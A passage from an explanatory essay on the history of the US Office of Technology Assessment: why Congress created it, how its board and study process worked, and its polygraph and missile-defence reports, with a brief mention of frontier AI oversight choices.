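# The US Office of Technology Assessment and the case for experts who advise legislators without ruling them

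## Why did Congress want its own experts?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the United States Congress that studied the effects of technology for congressional committees. Congress authorised it in 1972, opened it in early 1974 and stopped funding it in 1995. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). An OTA report typically set out possible courses of action, called policy options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and left the choice to Congress. The office is a well-known example of the principle that experts should advise elected politicians without governing in their place.

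Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, done to inform public decisions. Two congressional analysts, Hahn and Chalk (1972), gave members of Congress a fuller definition in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, two months after the law passed. It covered indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment and the economy as well as immediate ones, and it counted social inventions as technology alongside machines. They also said that technology assessment was not a search for harmful effects only, a ruling on whether anyone should use a technology, or a way of slowing it down. Opponents of the office had been making those charges for years.

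### Advice from the people who wanted the money

In the early 1960s, Congress voted on larger and more technical programmes every year. President Kennedy had promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and research and development took a growing share of the federal budget. Few members had any scientific training. Representative Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican on the House science committee, said in 1966 that most other committees handled subjects "on which the whole human race has had some experience". He called it a revelation to watch the one colleague with a scientific doctorate question expert witnesses, as Kunkle recounts in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), a history of the office's origins.

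The larger difficulty was that witnesses often had a stake in the outcome. Senator Edward Bartlett, an Alaska Democrat, told the Senate in 1963 that the president had the whole scientific community to advise him, while Congress had no independent source. Committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme, "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved it. Bartlett introduced a bill that August to create a congressional office of science and technology, but it never reached the floor. In December he told a House subcommittee that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions about the country's scientific resources that by law belonged to Congress. He wanted Congress to hire its own experts partly so that it could take back those decisions.

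George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the House science committee, made a similar point in the same year. He said that members were not scientists and had to take a great deal on faith, but were "not the rubber stamps" of the administration. James Fulton, a Republican on the committee, added that the budget office on which Congress relied for figures belonged to the executive branch and did not compare programmes on scientific grounds. The president's own science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, agreed that the executive had outrun Congress's ability to deal with it.

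In the 1960s Congress already had two support agencies, which are nonpartisan bodies that work for the legislature. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), called the Legislative Reference Service until 1970, answers research questions for members and committees. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending and examines how well programmes have worked. A third agency, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), followed in 1974; it projects the federal budget and estimates what bills would cost. Neither the CRS nor the GAO then had the staff or the mandate to examine a weapons system before Congress voted on it. Congress could grant or refuse the money, a form of control that Hahn and Chalk called "powerful but relatively unselective", since a vote on funding gives little guidance on which design to build or what else might serve the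 same purpose.

Several disputes at the end of the decade made the weakness harder to ignore. Two concerned the antiballistic missile, a system meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads, and the supersonic transport, a government-backed airliner that would fly faster than sound. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, an essay on how American legislators have used scientific advice, adds the future of the Apollo programme and quarrels over energy and the environment. Trust in the executive was also falling because the Johnson administration had misled Congress about the Vietnam War and the Nixon administration had credibility problems of its own. In Keiper's account, this mistrust finally moved Congress to act. Kunkle likewise ranks the wish for independent advice above environmental concern as the main cause.

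Some of President Nixon's science advisers had opposed both the missile system and the airliner in front of Congress. Nixon regarded this as insubordination and abolished his science advisory committee in January 1973. The law creating OTA had already passed, but the episode clearly illustrates the argument for it, because Congress could hear candid advice from the president's experts only as long as the president tolerated it.

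### From better advice to technology assessment

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, did more than any other member to turn the complaint into a law. From 1963 he chaired a House subcommittee charged with finding out what scientific advice Congress needed and where to get it. A 1964 staff study suggested that Congress make better use of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government on request, and add technically trained people to committee staffs and the Legislative Reference Service. It did not propose a new agency.

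Daddario's subcommittee then turned to the side effects of technology in general. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) had already drawn public attention to the damage done by pesticides. The term "technology assessment" first appeared in a public document in 1966. When Daddario introduced a bill for a new office in April 1970, he told the House that technology was probably the greatest single force in the country for both good and evil. He argued that almost every major ill could be traced in some way to a use of technology, and that almost every remedy would need better-managed technology. He supported science and wanted more public money for it.

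The bill therefore rested on two arguments. One was that somebody should look ahead at what technologies would do to society. The other was that Congress should not have to rely on the executive for its facts. Daddario told his subcommittee in 1970 that Congress could "assure its role as an equal branch" only with an independent source of technical information. The second argument was much easier to defend, and he and his allies relied on it more and more as opposition to the first grew.

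### The objections

Critics in industry and elsewhere suspected that assessment was regulation under a milder name. They called it "technology arrestment" and predicted that the agency would become an "Office of Technology Harassment". Some scientists feared that Congress would use it to micromanage their research. Daddario replied that the subcommittee had no plan to regulate "every gadget that comes down". He wanted Congress to understand the complicated programmes it was already paying for.

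Other opponents objected that nobody could do the job. The management writer Peter Drucker, who said the agency was bound "to be a fiasco", was among those who held that the long-term effects of new technologies are unknowable. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, made the fullest version of this case to the subcommittee. He argued that human societies are so complex and interconnected that no expert or committee could work out all the direct and indirect effects of a technology even in the past, let alone in the future. For pollution, he proposed that Congress instead charge each polluter a fee and let the market find the cheapest way to reduce the damage, which would require no expert forecast.

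Ruff's proposal is strong where private firms cause measurable harm. It helps much less with a missile system, which only the government buys and Congress must either fund or not. Congress would also face the difficulty of forecasting without forecasters of its own, because the agencies asking for money make forecasts too. Hahn and Chalk claimed only a modest role for the office here. They wrote that every policy decision rests on incomplete information, and that the purpose of technology assessment was to bring in as much information as there was. They also warned that it would be dangerous to expect too much too soon, because there were few successful large assessments to learn from.

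### The House debate of 1972

The bill reached the House floor on 8 February 1972, after Daddario had left Congress. Much of the debate concerned the office's power. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected that the committee's report described the office's governing board as a "policymaking body". John Davis, the Georgia Democrat now in charge of the bill, at once conceded "an unhappy choice of words" and promised that the office would make no policy. Marvin Esch, a Michigan Republican who supported the bill, went further and assured the House that the office was not even meant to recommend a course of action. Later that year, however, Hahn and Chalk still expected reports to go to committees with or without a recommendation, as seemed appropriate.

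Mosher argued that Congress needed better, independent advice. It was too often "flying blind", he said, and its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The office would serve Congress and have no other role.

Others thought it a waste of money. H. R. Gross, an Iowa Republican famous for his frugality, called it "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the GAO could not hire the few people needed. Mosher had argued earlier in the debate that the GAO examined programmes afterwards, whereas the new office would try to anticipate the consequences of a decision before Congress made it. He also said that the CRS did not do comprehensive studies of that kind and was not going to start.

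Lester Jayson, the head of the CRS's predecessor, had been less sure. He had told the subcommittee that his service or the GAO could reasonably take on the work, and that one agency would cost less to run than two. But he also saw a serious drawback, because any important assessment would cause controversy and his service had never had to defend its work in public against the interests it offended. This seems a better argument for a separate office than Mosher's, because extra staff would not have solved the problem of what happens to an agency after it publishes an unwelcome finding.

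The last dispute was over who would control the experts. The bill that reached the floor gave the board eleven members: four from Congress, four members of the public appointed by the president, the heads of the CRS and the GAO, and the office's director. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted the four appointees and the two agency heads as within the president's influence. Those six could choose the director, which made seven votes to four. By his count, the executive would have controlled an office meant to free Congress from it. Brooks proposed a board made up entirely of members of Congress, and the House agreed by 29 votes to 19. Negotiators from the two chambers later settled on six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party.

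The House passed the amended bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats favoured it by 180 to 39, while Republicans split almost evenly, with 76 for and 79 against. The Senate approved its version in September, and Nixon signed the act on 13 October 1972.

### "On tap, not on top"

People usually summarise what Davis and Mosher promised by saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top". The phrase suits OTA, and Kunkle describes John Gibbons, its director from 1979 to 1993, as emphasising "advice on tap".

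Most people who quote the phrase credit it to Winston Churchill, who certainly held the view. Langworth, in *Churchill, Wells, and Government by "Experts"*, reproduces parts of Churchill's 1901 letter to the novelist H. G. Wells, who had imagined a future republic governed by "capable, rational men". Churchill replied that "Expert knowledge is limited knowledge", and he thought that weighing the evidence of experts who disagree was itself the work of a lifetime. The phrase does not appear in the passages Langworth quotes, though they express the same idea.

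An earlier use of "on tap, not on top" is attributed to George William Russell, an Irish writer known as AE. According to History Ireland's *George Russell*, he became editor of *The Irish Homestead*, the weekly paper of the farmers' cooperative movement, in 1905 and continued in weekly journalism until 1930. If the phrase comes from those years, it is older than the 1931 essay in which the British political theorist Harold Laski complained that specialists lose their sense of proportion and rarely understand ordinary people. *Harold Laski on Experts and Expertise*, on the law blog Administrative Law Matters, uses the phrase to sum up Laski's argument, but its footnote for those words cites a later book, Marver Bernstein's 1955 study of American regulatory commissions. The Independent reports that the phrase was apparently popular in the 1950s. Bernstein's book provides a definite page and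 date. If Russell used the phrase in his weekly journalism, it is at least twenty-five years older than that book, but its first use remains uncertain.

In the advisory model, experts inform elected decision-makers, who remain free to ignore them. For example, if the owners of an apartment building find cracks in the balconies, they might hire an engineer to explain the possible repairs and the risk of waiting. The owners then vote on what to do, and they may decide to do nothing.

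Binding expert authority is an expert body's legal power to make decisions that take effect without a further vote by elected politicians. In the same building, a city inspector might order everyone off the balconies that afternoon, whatever the owners had decided. Elected politicians gave the inspector that power and can take it away by changing the law, but they do not vote on each order.

Epistocracy is rule in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. The owners would live under a small epistocracy if only those who had passed an exam in structural engineering could vote on repairs. Wells proposed roughly this kind of republic. Epistocracy changes who holds power in general, whereas the inspector has authority over one kind of decision.

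An obvious weakness of the advisory model is that the adviser may stay silent. The Independent describes a British minister who said on live television in the early 1990s, during the BSE (mad cow disease) epidemic, that there was "no conceivable risk" in eating beef. His science adviser, sitting beside him, saw a real risk but felt it was not his place to embarrass a minister in public. An inspector with the power to withdraw the beef from sale would not have needed the minister's agreement, but inspectors can also be wrong, and voters cannot easily remove them.

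Legislators face the same choice with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models hold much of the technical evidence about them and have a lot of money at stake, as the agencies behind the missile and airliner programmes did. Legislators can employ their own experts to interpret that evidence, or they can give an expert body the power to forbid a model's release.

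## How was the office governed, and how did it produce a report?

The Office of Technology Assessment could only collect evidence and report on it. It had no power to approve, forbid or pay for a technology. Under the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, members of Congress set the office's policies, chose its director and controlled which subjects it studied, mostly through the board.

### The board, the director and the council

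The president pro tempore of the Senate and the Speaker of the House appointed the board's members, three from each party in each chamber. The parties therefore had equal seats however large the majority in Congress was, whereas most congressional committees give the majority an advantage. The chair alternated between the chambers every two years, when a new Congress began. The board appointed the director, who sat on it without a vote, for six years but could remove him or her sooner. A party-line vote would tie, so neither party could dismiss a director alone.

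The chair of any congressional committee could order a study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also request studies, as could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not order one.

The board could issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) by majority vote. Executive agencies also had to give the office any information or technical help it asked for. Keiper reports that the board apparently never issued a subpoena, and that many outsiders were glad to help without one.

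The act barred the office from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so its analysts worked mostly from evidence other people had produced. If the published studies of a device were poor, the analysts could report that or pay somebody else to do better ones, but they could not test the device themselves.

Congress also created an advisory council to bring in outside experts. Ten members came from the public, and the other two were the heads of the GAO and the CRS. The council reviewed the office's work only when the board asked it to, and the board soon showed that it had little intention of asking. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat and the board's first chair, wanted a study of generic drugs because manufacturers and government experts had given his health subcommittee contradictory testimony. The council was not due to meet for another month, but in Kunkle's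 account, Senator Ernest Hollings called it "ridiculous" to wait, and Emilio Daddario, by then the office's first director, agreed to go ahead.

The council's chair, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975. He complained that the office was focusing on immediate problems and neglecting the long-term effects of new technology, which Daddario originally wanted it to watch for. Brown was probably right about the neglect. But the board's members were legislators with bills to write, and an office that chose its own long-term subjects would have been less useful to them.

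### Money and staff

The office's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2019 dollars, it grew from $8.6 million to $33.4 million, which was slightly below its 1992 peak of $35.1 million.

The number of staff is harder to establish. The office reported 42 people in 1974 and 151 in 1977. Congress then capped staff at 130, and raised the cap to 139 for 1984 and 143 from 1985. Yet the reported figure rose from 143 in 1991 to 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the office may have started counting contractors.

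Another possible explanation is that the limit of 143 did not include temporary staff. *The Assessment Process*, the Office of Technology Assessment's description of its methods, gives a staff of about 200, two-thirds of them researchers, and reports that about 40% of the researchers had temporary appointments to work on particular studies. That comes to about 53 temporary researchers, close to the difference of 57 between the total staff and the limit.

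The researchers came from many fields. The office had 131 analysts at the end of 1992, according to its *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), a critical review by five staff members. Of the analysts, 45% had their highest degree in natural science or engineering, and 25% in social science. Few had worked in Congress, and some former project directors considered this a flaw in how the office recruited.

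### The crisis of 1977

An equal number of seats for each party did not prevent one member from dominating the board. Daddario resigned as director in May 1977, a few months after Kennedy became chair for the second time. William Safire, a conservative columnist and former speechwriter for President Nixon, claimed that Kennedy had forced Daddario out to give the job to one of his own aides. *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire* (Norman, 1977) identified Safire's source as Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican and the board's vice chair. Holt resigned within a week of Daddario and said that Kennedy and his allies had left her without influence.

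Holt had lost three arguments with Kennedy. Kennedy opposed reappointing J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, to the advisory council. He cited Bucy's poor attendance, but Holt thought the real reason was Bucy's opinions. Kennedy also wanted the council to review the office's performance, and Holt expected it to favour him. The third argument was over a quick study of the evidence behind a proposed ban on the sweetener saccharin, which Holt said Kennedy wanted only to support a position he already held.

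The board rarely voted on major questions. When it did, Norman reports, the dissenters were Holt, the two other House Republicans and Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat. No Republican senator joined them. An even split between the parties could stop one from outvoting the other, but it could not restrain a determined chair whom members of both were willing to follow. Kennedy was also one of the few members who took much interest. Senator Richard Schweiker, a Pennsylvania Republican, left the board a week after Holt because he no longer had time for it.

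The evidence that Kennedy forced Daddario out is weak. Safire and Holt were political opponents of Kennedy, and Daddario denied the story. In a resignation letter quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*, he wrote that he had always planned to leave once the office's first phase was over. However, according to Keiper, a prominent Democrat on the board also accused Kennedy of using the office for his "personal political purposes".

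More seriously, most of the senators on the board had placed their own aides on the office's staff. An analyst who owed the job to a senator might then work on a study that the same senator hoped to use. Other officials at the office complained that these appointments did not fit its nonpartisan role. That summer Congress gave the office a budget of just over $7 million, about $1.6 million less than it had requested, and ordered it to reduce its staff.

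The next director was Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware. The heads of the National Academy of Sciences and its sister bodies for engineering and medicine had warned him not to take the job unless he could hire and fire staff. He ended the board's practice of placing aides on the staff. Two powerful senators, one from each party, objected, and one threatened to halve the office's budget. Peterson later told Keiper that he had replied, "I would rather have half the budget and a credible organization". The quotation comes from his memory, but the board did lose control over staff appointments.

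Peterson then tried to choose the office's subjects as well. He drew up a list of priorities with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. The list included a study of population growth that discussed contraception, which angered Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the board. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half. His former deputy later said that he had been too committed to environmentalism to run an objective office.

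Keiper credits Peterson with giving the office the independence it badly needed, while Kunkle believes that his search for autonomy nearly destroyed the office. Both judgments seem right, because they concern different kinds of independence. After Peterson left, the office kept its freedom to choose its staff, and the board and the committees kept control over what the staff studied.

John Gibbons, the physicist who followed Peterson, accepted this division. He surveyed the committees every year about their needs and stopped the cost overruns on the office's contracts. In *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, the Associated Press reporter Reppert (1988) wrote that the office had largely overcome the suspicion that it was Kennedy's private brain trust. By then it had also survived a bitter dispute over its reports on missile defence.

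### From request to report

A study usually began with informal talks between the office's staff and the staff of a committee. Keiper reports that the office's analysts sometimes planted the idea. The committee's chair then sent a formal request. The act allowed a chair to do this alone, but Keiper says the office required the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, to keep requests from becoming too partisan. The office described most requests as coming from both the chair and the senior minority member, and many as having the support of more than one committee. It usually also consulted the leaders of other interested committees, so that a powerful member would not be taken by surprise.

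The staff checked whether they had the people and money for the study, whether they could say anything useful, and whether both parties wanted it. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead. By that point, senior members of both parties had agreed that the question was worth asking, so even if they disliked the answer, it was harder for them to say that the office had picked the subject to help one side.

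A project director ran each study with a team of two to six analysts. For every major study, the office also set up an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject, and deliberately chose members who disagreed. For example, the panel for a 1993 study of the costs and profits of drug research included economists, activists and drug company officials. Each panel met two or three times. Its members suggested approaches and criticised drafts, but they did not have to agree with each other and could not veto anything. The office alone was responsible for the conclusions.

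This arrangement let opponents point out errors before publication and made it harder for an interest group to claim afterwards that nobody had listened to it. But a panel could still leave people out, and lobbyists rarely speak for the general public. The 1993 reviewers judged that about a third of the reports they read analysed the interested parties' positions poorly or only fairly well.

Hahn and Chalk expected in 1972 that contractors would carry out the assessments while a small staff supervised them. Contractors did write many of the early reports, but the office's own analysts gradually took over most of the writing. The 1993 reviewers examined 18 reports in detail and found that about half of the teams held workshops and about half reviewed the existing literature. Roughly 40% used case studies, 30% used reports from contractors, and only about 20% used quantitative analysis. Keiper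 estimates that the office consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year, while the office itself counted nearly 5,000 panellists and workshop participants.

Staff and outside experts reviewed the draft, often in several rounds. After the director approved it, the board reviewed it and authorised its release. The committees that requested the study received the report first, every member of Congress received a summary, and the office then published the full report. The board could withhold a report from the public for national security reasons or under the exemptions in the law on public records.

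Before the final report was finished, analysts helped committees by briefing congressional staff, testifying at hearings and commenting on draft bills. This took time away from the report, and the 1993 reviewers mention a team that spent as many hours analysing bills as on the whole assessment.

A full assessment usually took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars. Once established, the office published 20 to 30 reports a year, which at that price would have cost $10 million to $15 million. Since a Congress lasts two years, a committee that requested a study in the first few months of a Congress might not receive it until that Congress was nearly over. Critics later cited this delay as a reason to close the office.

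Shorter studies were possible. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six months of staff time, and a single analyst finished a detailed study of car fuel economy in 15 months. Both had experienced project directors who already knew something about the subject. The 1993 reviewers suggested more experiments of this kind, with smaller panels and payments to get drafts reviewed faster. One of the outside experts they consulted strongly disagreed, arguing that each quick study took people away from longer-term questions, which nobody else in the federal government had time to consider. A late report could also be useful to a later Congress, and the reviewers knew of several laws that closely resembled reports published about five years earlier.

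### The polygraph study

The office's 1983 study of the polygraph, or lie detector, shows how it handled a narrower question. A polygraph records signs such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Examiners look for reactions they associate with lying.

The House Committee on Government Operations requested the report in a letter dated 3 February 1983 from its chair, Jack Brooks, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton. Brooks had persuaded the House in 1972 to put only members of Congress on the office's board. The Reagan administration was moving to give polygraph tests to many more federal employees, both to find the source of leaks and to screen people with access to secrets, and employees who refused a test could face adverse consequences. One of the committee's subcommittees also heard Richard Willard, a Justice Department official, testify about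 the president's policy. The quarterly of the American Polygraph Association (1983) reprinted his testimony in the same issue as the office's report.

The committee asked only whether the polygraph test worked. In the foreword to its report, the Office of Technology Assessment said it had not considered privacy, ethics or constitutional questions. It also left out whether the test was useful in practice, which is a separate question because a test that cannot detect lies might still help an employer if people confess out of fear of it.

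The analysts studied how examiners conduct a test, surveyed how federal agencies used it, and evaluated both the individual studies and earlier reviews of the research. They ran no experiments of their own. The Office of Technology Assessment divided the individual studies into field studies, which use real investigations, and analog studies, which use simulated ones such as a staged theft. Researchers often cannot be certain who lied in a real investigation, although they do know in a simulated one, where the volunteers have little to lose if the examiner catches them.

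The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) appeared in November, nine months after the request. It was a technical memorandum rather than a full assessment, which helps explain the speed. The analysts declined to give a single figure for the polygraph's accuracy because the test was too complex and research results varied too widely, according to the official abstract by NCJRS (1983), a federal library service for criminal justice.

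They found that in criminal investigations, the polygraph detected deception better than chance, but with error rates that "could be considered significant". The available research did not support using it to screen employees. They also judged that researchers had only partly developed the theory behind the test.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why screening would be difficult even with a fairly accurate test. Suppose a department tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test catches 9 out of 10 spies and wrongly accuses 1 out of 10 honest people. It would then flag 9 spies and 999 honest employees, so fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged would be spies. Now suppose the police use the same test on 10 suspects, one of whom committed the crime. On average it would flag 0.9 guilty people and 0.9 innocent people, so about half of those flagged would be guilty. The results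 differ, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases, because honest people outnumber liars by much more in the first.

In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the test. Keiper writes that the act was based "in no small part" on the office's findings. This is plausible, since the office had found no scientific support for using the test to screen people, as employers do with job applicants. But the connection is less direct than Keiper's account suggests, because the act came five years after the findings and the committee had asked about federal employees, whereas the act restricted private employers and left the government free to continue testing.

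Some federal agencies continued polygraph screening. The Department of Energy did not stop screening applicants and employees without a specific cause until October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007). The office's advice therefore had the least effect on the people the original request concerned. Officials were entitled to disregard it, and Congress passed no law to stop them.

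### Did the office really avoid recommendations?

The polygraph memorandum answered a factual question and left Congress to decide what to do. It had no chapter of policy options. Full assessments normally set out several possible policies, but most people who worked with the office assumed that it was not allowed to recommend one. Marvin Esch had assured the House of this in 1972.

In 1993, staff reviewers looked for a rule against recommendations in the office's reports. They found no prohibition in the act and no written policy from the board or any director. The act allowed the board itself to issue a recommendation only if a majority of its members agreed. Because the parties had equal numbers on the board, a majority required at least one vote from each.

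The reviewers were surprised to find what could be considered recommendations in 7 of the 18 reports. Some were explicit and others implicit. Former congressional staff said a report could make an implicit recommendation by presenting one option more favourably than the rest or by offering only one general course of action. The reviewers thought the evidence justified the advice in three of the seven reports, including one on the transport of hazardous materials. In other cases the advice seemed to reflect the analysts' own preferences, and they gave no reasons for it. The office's programme managers had chosen all 18 reports as examples of good analysis, so the proportion among its other reports may have been different.

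The office avoided making recommendations mainly for political reasons. It depended on both parties for its money, and Keiper argues that offering a range of options was the only way to keep the trust of a bipartisan board. Most of the congressional staff the reviewers interviewed agreed that recommendations were risky. Many added that the office might have a duty to state a preference if the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one way of reaching a given goal. Some legislators wanted more than that. A leading congressman once complained to the *New York Times* that "we need clear strategic advice" instead of a list of options.

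According to the reviewers, the CRS banned recommendations almost completely, while the GAO, another support agency, made them routinely. OTA had no consistent practice, and its analysts disagreed about what the policy was.

A list of options can favour one side even without a recommendation, because somebody chooses what goes on it. One outside expert criticised the office for usually proposing more federal intervention and neglecting markets and state governments. The reviewers did not investigate whether the criticism was justified, but they found that only a few of the 18 reports included an option for a smaller federal role. They pointed out that Congress had asked for the studies and that federal action is what Congress controls. That explanation is reasonable, but a legislator who wanted the federal government to do less would still have found few options to choose from.

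The options were also often the weakest part of a report. In about eight of the 18, the reviewers found little or no analysis of what each option would cost, whether it would work or what other effects it might have. Project directors admitted that they had put more effort into describing the problem. When the reviewers asked how the options had been developed, the most common answers were that the staff had brainstormed or that the project director had come up with them by "sitting and thinking". Congressional staff told the reviewers that options without analysis were of no use.

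This criticism seems more damaging than the one about occasional recommendations, because legislators then had to get the missing analysis from the agencies and companies with an interest in the decision.

### The National Academies' approach

The National Academies, a group of private bodies that includes the National Academy of Sciences, also advise Congress but work differently. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon University professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says they generally bring together diverse experts to agree on a recommendation to Congress. He argues that many members "do not want to be told what to do" and would rather have a trustworthy account of their options.

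A committee that has to reach a consensus can publish only what all its members will accept, so it has to settle, soften or omit its disagreements. OTA's staff, by contrast, wrote the report themselves and could describe a disagreement on the panel without resolving it. Legislators could then see where the experts disagreed and whether the dispute was about facts or values.

On the other hand, a consensus is informative if the people who reached it started from different positions. If industry scientists and their critics agree that a chemical is dangerous, a legislator learns more from that than from a list of their arguments. A recommendation is also harder to ignore quietly, because anyone can see whether the government has followed it.

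OTA and the National Academy of Sciences can be compared directly because both reviewed the polygraph. In 2002 the Academy questioned the test's scientific validity, particularly for screening applicants rather than investigating specific events. OTA had drawn nearly the same distinction 19 years earlier. The Academy also made recommendations, and some members of Congress urged the Department of Energy to stop using the polygraph for general screening. The department took four years to change its rules, and it defended the new ones as closer to what the Academy had recommended.

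## Did expert analysis change what legislators decided?

The Office of Technology Assessment issued roughly 750 publications, including a few hundred book-length assessments, on subjects as varied as coal slurry and contact lenses. According to Keiper, in a single month it published reports on Russian nuclear proliferation, hip fractures in people over fifty, drug abuse and virtual reality for combat training. The publication count measures how much the office produced, but it is much harder to determine whether a report ever changed a member of Congress's decision.

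The office's three reports on missile defence left an unusually full record. They also caused more anger than anything else it published.

### Carter's paper on missile defence

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". It was a research programme on shooting down Soviet missiles, partly with space-based weapons.

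The office expected questions from Congress and hired Ashton Carter to study lasers, particle beams and similar weapons. Carter, who later became secretary of defense, was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had once worked for the office. When he was about halfway through, two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Republican Larry Pressler and the Democrat Paul Tsongas, asked the office to publish his findings before a hearing in April 1984. The office issued them as a background paper, which it used to explore a new subject or support a larger study. Carter had no advisory panel, and the board did not have to approve his paper.

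*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) concentrated on the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when a missile's rockets are burning. The rockets give off so much heat that the missile is hard to disguise, and destroying it also destroys every warhead on board. But the defender must attack from space and has little time. The American MX missile burned for about three minutes and the Soviet SS-18 for about five. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in less than a minute, while still inside the atmosphere, if its payload were 25% smaller. Some of the proposed beams could not reach it there. The Soviet Union could therefore weaken a very expensive defence by building faster-burning missiles.

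Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defence was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it, and he believed most informed people in defence technology agreed. He did not reject imperfect defences in the same way. He listed six purposes they might serve, such as protecting American missiles in their silos, and eight side effects, such as a Soviet defence that would make those missiles less useful.

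Many people missed this distinction. Keiper, for example, applies the "so remote" judgment to a missile defence that works "as advertised", and other commentators thought Carter had dismissed missile defence altogether. They also thought the paper stated the office's official position. The office's director, John Gibbons, encouraged that impression by reading long passages from the paper to the Senate committee.

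### The Pentagon's complaint and the charge of bias

On 4 June 1984, the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper. The Defense Department complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the department's criticisms to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. All three praised Carter's work and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it.

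That November the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published a long attack on the paper. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, accused some of the office's staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the president's programme ahead of balanced analysis. He dismissed the three reviewers as opponents of missile defence but gave evidence only for Townes. He overlooked a better objection. Carter's paper thanks Kent by name for his help, so at least one of the reviewers was judging work he had contributed to.

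Warner reported that a Pentagon study team, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and three prominent physicists had found serious technical faults in the paper. He did not describe the faults, so his article is poor evidence that Carter's physics was wrong.

He was more persuasive about procedure, because the office had published its most controversial paper without its usual safeguards. Carter's contract cost $29,700, $300 below the amount that would have required Gibbons to get the board's approval. Board members received the paper the day before Pressler released it. Carter had recently co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which strongly opposed the programme. At the office's workshop on arms control in space that January, Warner counted only one clear supporter of missile defence among about two dozen participants.

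Warner also accused the office of revealing secrets. An Army official had read a draft and warned that it contained sensitive material, and nobody had given the paper a formal security clearance. Carter wrote that classified details were unnecessary because the important physics was well known. Senator Orrin Hatch, a member of the board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. The FBI said it could not act without a request from the board or one of the executive agencies involved. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to make one, partly because it would have had to publicly identify the sensitive passages.

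Despite all this, Warner did not want Congress to close the office. He thought its quality controls were generally as careful as those of the other support agencies, and that Congress needed analysis independent of industry, lobbyists and the executive. He sensibly proposed that the board approve every publication and that the office print the reply of any executive agency whose information it had used. His proposal to let advisory panels veto reports was much riskier, because a panel whose members were chosen because they disagreed could have blocked almost any report.

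### The full assessment of 1985

The board had ordered a full assessment of missile defence in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out. This time the study had a 21-member advisory panel, which included Carter and Frederick Seitz, one of the three physicists who had criticised him, as well as executives from the large defence contractors Rockwell, Lockheed and Martin Marietta. While the study was under way, Warner complained that opponents of the programme outnumbered sympathisers on the panel by about four to one.

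The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) was meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. It gave four arguments for the missile defence programme and four against. Supporters hoped that defences would become cheaper than the missiles needed to overcome them, which would give the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate cuts. Opponents expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles instead. They also feared that in a crisis, a country with a partial defence might be tempted to strike first, because its defence would work much better against the few missiles its enemy had left after the attack.

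The analysts themselves found that the survival of the American population "appears impossible to achieve" if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it, and added that the Reagan administration seemed to agree. This was close to the main conclusion of Carter's paper, which the Pentagon had asked the office to withdraw 15 months earlier. But they also found that the technology was "reasonably well in hand" for a more limited system, which could make an attack on missile silos much more costly. Nobody could yet say how well an affordable system would work.

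Politicians could take what suited them from the report. In the Los Angeles Times article *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*, Representative Les Aspin, the Democratic chair of the House Armed Services Committee, warned that the country might spend billions only to find that "we have bought ourselves greater instability". The analysts had described instability as a risk of the programme, but they had also described the opportunities it offered. A Pentagon spokesman rejected Aspin's conclusion but admitted that he had not seen the report.

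### "A modest fraction"

In a spending law for fiscal 1986, Congress asked for a third study, on whether missile defence was feasible, whether the system could survive an attack on it, and whether anyone could write the necessary software. By then the Pentagon had a more definite plan. The first phase would consist of hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small rockets, and thousands of ground-launched interceptors.

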